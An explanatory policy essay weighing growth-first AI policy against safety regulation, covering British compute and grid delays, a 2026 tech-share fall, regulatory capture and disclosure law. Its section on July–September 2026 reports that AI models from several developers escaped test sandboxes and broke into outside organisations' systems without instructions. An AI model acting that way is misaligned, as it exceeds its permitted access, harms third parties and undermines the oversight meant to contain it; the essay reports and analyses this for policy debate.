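The table follows Britain's AI infrastructure from promise to use. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

| Stage | Progress by January 2026 |
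|---|---|
| Pledged | £68 billion |
| Sites chosen | Five AI Growth Zones: Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire |
| Ground preparation | One of the first four zones |
| Computing in operation | 21 exaflops, up from 2 in 2024; the target for 2030 is 420 |

Computing capacity has increased tenfold to 21 exaflops, but that is only 5% of the 420 exaflops targeted for 2030. Meeting the target would require capacity to grow by about 82% a year for five years. The planned twentyfold increase from the 2025 level matches Matt Clifford's recommendation for public research computers. If the figures cover those machines, progress depends mainly on the Treasury, and no AI law would make much difference.

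The private projects are harder to follow because companies announce them in flexible terms. When OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale, it said it would explore using up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later, wording that also allows for a much smaller project. The plan for the original American Stargate was similarly flexible. Its backers planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, though most people remember the larger number.

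OpenAI later signed something firmer than a plan, a $300 billion, five-year contract for computing from Oracle, which would supply 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for Stargate. But the contract does not begin until 2027, and Oracle has to finance and build the data centres. Lenders and customers can also become more cautious after a deal is announced. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (November 2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, mentioned that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nscale and two other companies.

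In Britain, the biggest obstacle is electricity. City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) reports that data-centre developers routinely wait eight to ten years for a grid connection, particularly around London and the South East. A company that joined the queue in January 2026 might get power between 2034 and 2036, long after the government's deadline. Ben Pritchard, whose company supplies power systems to data centres, said growth had been "held back largely by constraints around power availability". He has a commercial interest in that view, but the length of the queue supports it.

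Britain had no safety law for frontier models, so such a law could not have caused these waits. It would not lengthen them either. If Britain required a four-month test before a model's release, the developer could run the test while its data centre waited for a cable, and the project would open on the same day as it would have without the test.

Other kinds of regulation do slow construction. Companies need planning permission to build, and the rules for the grid queue set the order in which they are connected. AI Growth Zones are meant to relax these rules or speed up the process, and they could bring in more investment if the power is supplied. The argument that regulation holds back AI in Britain may therefore be correct for planning rules but not for AI safety rules.

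Unclear rules may also hold back the companies that would use AI. The business professor Feng Li argues in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that British firms hesitate to adopt AI because of ambiguous regulation, unclear liability and weak ways of checking that AI is safe. But City AM found that businesses largely welcome Britain's flexible approach, so not all companies want more detailed rules.

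### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

On 5 November 2026, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the fall to investors' fear that Democrats would restrict AI and data centres. If that is right, the expectation of regulation caused a larger loss in one day than any cost economists have attributed to the GDPR.

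Investors had reason to worry about data centres. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that voters in ten states considered 41 ballot measures on data centres and supported some form of restriction in all but one. The incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. The results were known on Wednesday morning, and the market rose that day. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reports that the big fall came on Thursday, after heavy selling in Asia overnight and weak results from technology companies. The table shows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

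| Date | Event | S&P 500 at close |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Election Day | About 7,570 |
| 4 November | Rally after the results | 7,689 |
| 5 November | AI shares plunge | About 7,350 |
| 6 November | Small rebound | About 7,370 |
| 11 November | AI shares recover | 7,619 |

The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on Thursday, but that night it was about 2.9% below its Election Day level. The Dow Jones, an index of thirty large companies, had lost only about 0.5% over the two days since the election. By 11 November the S&P 500 was above its Election Day level, though nothing had happened to make Democrats less likely to regulate AI.

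Economists would examine this with an event study, which estimates how much a share price moved beyond what would normally be expected. Suppose a chip company's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 4%, the shares should fall by about 6%. If they fall by 10%, the abnormal return is −4%, and only that part needs an explanation beyond the market's fall.

For the midterms, this simple method would make the effect look too small, because AI companies make up so much of the American market that when their share prices fall, the benchmark falls too. A better benchmark would exclude them.

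The study would also need a precise date for the news and a way to allow for what investors already expected. Share prices react to surprises, so if most investors predicted a Democratic victory, much of the effect came before the election. For example, *Weapons and wealth* (Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati, 2025) found that defence shares made much of their gain before the official announcement of Europe's recent plan to increase defence spending.

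Most of all, the study would need companies that differ in how much the election threatened them. Italy's privacy regulator created a similar difference between companies when it temporarily banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban.

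For the midterms, economists could compare companies planning data centres in Texas or Ohio with similar companies building in states where the election changed little. They could also rank companies by how much they discuss AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) measures this by searching transcripts of companies' calls with analysts. A similar ranking would have to use calls from before the election, so that the fall itself could not influence it.

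Some of the pattern fits a fear of data-centre restrictions. On 5 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 9% and several data-centre operators lost more than 14%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google, each lost 2.2%. If investors had mainly feared safety rules for frontier models, Alphabet's shares should have fallen further, because it develops some of the world's best models.

But AI shares were already falling. The Straits Times reports that the broader Nasdaq Composite had dropped nearly 12% from its 6 October record, and that the latest fall was its fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October. Rising interest rates had made it expensive for data-centre companies to borrow. CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and after the fall, insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $12.70 a year. The Associated Press's *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*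 (2026) attributes much of the later recovery to CoreWeave's better-than-expected results.

An event study would have to show that 5 November was unusual even for such a volatile autumn, and it may not have been. On 23 November, the S&P 500 rose by 4.7% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). That move was slightly bigger than the post-election fall, though no government had changed a rule on AI. On 4 December, the Nasdaq fell by another 2.4% after a report that Nvidia would delay a financial filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

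Even a well-designed event study would measure shareholders' expectations, and a $2.5 trillion loss in market value does not mean that companies will spend $2.5 trillion less. Analysts at the bank UBS more usefully estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the new data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028. From 2027, economists can check this estimate by comparing permits and building work in states that restrict data centres with those in states that do not.

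## Whether growth-first policy weakens oversight

Investment figures can show what safety rules cost a country, but they don't measure how growth-first policy affects safety. Critics of this policy expect governments to undercut one another's rules, become dependent on the companies they should restrain, and delay action until AI is too widespread to control. They also worry that safety staff will lose influence inside companies. In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests, giving both sides concrete cases to debate.

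### Competition in deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals. The belief makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and if being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong, and that if every country acts on them, they will all face more dangerous AI without any of them gaining a lasting lead.

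Suppose countries A and B can each choose strict or lax rules. If only one is lax, it takes industry worth 6 points from the other. Each lax country also makes accidents more likely, which lowers each country's score by 4 points because software crosses borders. The table lists A's score first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 0, 0 | −10, +2 |
| A is lax | +2, −10 | −8, −8 |

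Each country does better with lax rules whatever the other does, so both end up at −8 instead of 0. But if the industry were worth only 3 points, a country that alone had lax rules would gain 3 and lose 4, leaving it worse off. The race happens only if the industry a country can win is worth more than the harm it suffers from its own lax rules.

Abiri thinks a lead in AI is worth little because leads disappear quickly. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Still, even a short lead can be valuable. In 2026, British officials used frontier models to find weaknesses in government software, which helps most if they finish before attackers get similar models.

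Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, but cleared most leading models within weeks once they had standardised the paperwork. America's drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But Abiri grants that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major American banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He also cites a survey to show that investors want clear rules, but it is about digital assets, not AI.

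AI companies reply that a country that regulates alone loses its industry. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers move to wherever oversight is weakest. This argument is most convincing for countries like Britain and Australia. Their rules can do little to prevent an accident at an American laboratory, and making those rules lax adds little to the danger, so even a small amount of industry may seem worth attracting. The argument is least convincing for the United States, where most of the leading developers already are.

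Governments sometimes weaken rules to compete. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI required a licence in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement. Governments also copy stricter rules from elsewhere. California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Japan and Australia planned binding rules in 2026 while the US federal government still relied mostly on voluntary ones.

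### Dependence on the companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, which can happen without bribery. A government that wants AI companies to invest, give advice and share their models has reason not to upset them.

SB 53 shows how industry pressure can shape a law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some kinds of incident would now count only if they caused harm.

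This is lobbying, which is not the same as regulatory capture. Some of the objections may have been right, and the higher revenue threshold does spare smaller companies. Showing capture would require evidence that officials put the companies' interests ahead of the public's, and such evidence is hard to find even where capture occurs.

People also move between government, research and industry. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Matt Clifford moved to Anthropic after advising the British government. An official who might want a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though none of these moves proves that anyone gave biased advice.

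Oversight bodies depend more directly on AI companies for access to models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Public bodies that rely on voluntary access, such as CAISI and its British counterpart, could face the same choice between a restricted investigation and none.

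The best argument for giving companies a role in oversight is that regulators need their knowledge. Officials who wrote tests for frontier models without consulting their developers would probably write bad ones. The Carnegie paper therefore favours letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks the results. This is sensible, but it requires inspectors whom companies cannot turn away, and SB 53 lost its requirement for independent audits.

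Governments that depend on AI companies sometimes still take action against them. California is home to many of the largest AI companies, yet it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. OpenAI originally opposed California's SB 53 but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or realised that its smaller rivals would find a stricter law harder to obey.

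### Budgets for safety staff

Laws can also affect safety by influencing arguments inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave other AI development priority over responsible AI work, such as checks for bias, privacy or safety. Staff complained of small teams and short deadlines, and managers often resisted when the work cost money or delayed a launch.

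Staff who ask for more testing have a better argument when a law is expected. A manager can easily refuse two extra testers if the only reason is that more testing would be responsible, but less easily if the company must show its test results to a regulator next August. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation can lead companies to fund this work and write internal policies before anyone enforces a law.

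Postponing a law may therefore have a downside that governments overlook. When the EU gave developers of hiring software another 16 months to comply, some safety teams probably lost their best argument for spending money in 2026. The Commission counted the savings to businesses, but companies save money by skipping useful tests as well as useless paperwork.

No study in the review measured what happened to budgets after a government delayed a law. Most relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Few covered generative AI. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study frontier laboratories, where staff may have more influence or less.

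A law can also produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and writes documents without changing its products. Earlier research found this pattern among American employers responding to anti-discrimination law. A critic of regulation could fairly say that a company's bigger compliance budget doesn't prove that its AI is safer.

Customers can apply some of the same pressure. In some of the studies, companies took the work of explaining AI decisions more seriously once customers asked for it. But customers cannot see how a laboratory contains an unreleased model, so they are unlikely to demand better containment.

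Companies' public promises have not filled this gap. A Future of Life Institute assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### When to regulate

*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may lock in a bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Waiting also lets hospitals and government departments build their work around a model, which makes a rule that could take it off the market much more disruptive. Britain's fear of losing the newest models is harder to dismiss in 2026 than it would have been in 2023, because more organisations now rely on them.

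In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut down their models. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress had told him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up the state's AI policy by about two years.

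But Newsom had good reason to warn in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". Anthropic's models below California's computing threshold have since supported his point, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold.

Rules that are easy to revise would reduce the risk of acting early. Deng and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which has annexes that officials can update. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust parts of SB 53 by regulation, so bigger changes need a new law.

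The Carnegie paper defends SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma because the law gathers evidence now to help legislators write better laws later. This works only if companies have to report the most informative accidents.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

Between July and September, four leading developers publicly acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. The table draws on KQED; Mousicos (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*; Claims Journal (2026), *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*; and Ortutay (2026), *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

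| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An automated attacker had breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had breached three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | One of its models had hacked another company |
| By 30 September | Google | Its models had also entered companies' systems |

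OpenAI said it had also told law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack. It was less open about other incidents. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed, and the Australian government heard about the break-in at its health website only in September.

California's SB 53 did not require any of the companies to report these incidents. Jonathan Snow, an official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). Constantin reports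 that the Anthropic and Meta incidents did not trigger the law either.

Even a report to the state might not have reached the public. CalMatters (2025) notes that people cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that the state will publish its first summary of them in 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, by default every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and these summaries are also confidential.

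Other laws may have applied. California requires companies to disclose some data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked, in this case Hugging Face. Under the EU AI Act, developers report serious incidents to regulators, not to the public.

It is hard to say whether stricter rules would have prevented the incidents. All four companies worked under similarly light American rules, so there is no strictly regulated laboratory to compare them with. The models were also undergoing cybersecurity tests, and stricter laws would probably have required more such tests.

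State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill's outside audits might have revealed weak containment. Its shutdown requirement would probably have helped less, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test.

Light-touch policy failed at disclosure. The public learned about the incidents from the companies, victims and journalists, and officials still cannot say how many others there were. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks, but it did not capture some of the most useful evidence of the year. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for an ordinary hack, but a frontier safety law should cover an AI model that attacks strangers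 without instructions.

Defenders of voluntary rules can point out that most of the companies came forward although no law required them to, and then changed their behaviour. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that laboratories and security firms were reconsidering how they test models. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026).

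CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Both the companies and the governor acted only after AI models had broken into other people's systems.

### Whether trust leads to use

Supporters of safety rules often argue that people will not use AI they distrust. Distrust is common. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought so in October, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* covered 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

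Someone can use a chatbot every day and still think its makers should slow down. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's AI agent in six weeks. That is a lot for a new product, but under 3% of the two countries' population. The figure doesn't show how many people kept using the agent, or whether people worried about AI were less likely to sign up.

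It is also unclear whether AI laws create trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) reports low trust in AI in France and Germany, which have the EU AI Act, and in the United States and Britain, which have no comparable law. In China, which has binding rules for public chatbots, 68% of people trust AI, compared with 76% in India and 79% in Nigeria. Differences in AI law do not explain this pattern well, although the EU's rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect and could still increase trust.

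The trust argument is more plausible for organisations than for individuals. A hospital cannot back out of a purchase as easily as a person can quickly try a free chatbot and drop it, so the hospital has more reason to wait for independent tests and clear liability rules. This may help explain the shallow adoption that a British minister described.

Polls cannot show whether safety rules increase AI adoption, because they record how people feel, not what they would do under different rules. A difference-in-differences study of hospitals under a new liability rule would provide better evidence. Until then, governments should justify safety rules mainly by the harm they prevent and treat any increase in adoption as an added benefit.

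### The case for putting opportunity first

The Tony Blair Institute, which wants governments to embrace AI, argues that an opportunity-led policy can also make AI safer. On this view, people distrust AI partly because they doubt their governments can manage it. A government that uses AI to fix everyday frustrations with public services would earn trust and could then carry out harder reforms. It would also gain technical skills it needs to oversee AI.

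The institute warns that frightened governments choose crude measures, such as bans on new data centres. It compares these with the political reaction to nuclear accidents, which it says held back clean energy for decades and raised emissions. A badly chosen safety rule can indeed cause harm. In the article, published on 15 July, the institute said that AI had not yet had an equivalent moment. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

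That attack did much less harm than Chernobyl, but it lets supporters of oversight use the nuclear comparison too. If one bad accident can set an industry back for decades, preventing such an accident also supports growth.

The institute wants professional bodies to test AI systems, certify them and audit their risks, and it wants people harmed by AI to be able to seek redress. This takes money, trained staff and often legal powers. A government that followed all of this advice would be enthusiastic about AI and would also check it more thoroughly than Britain or the United States does now.
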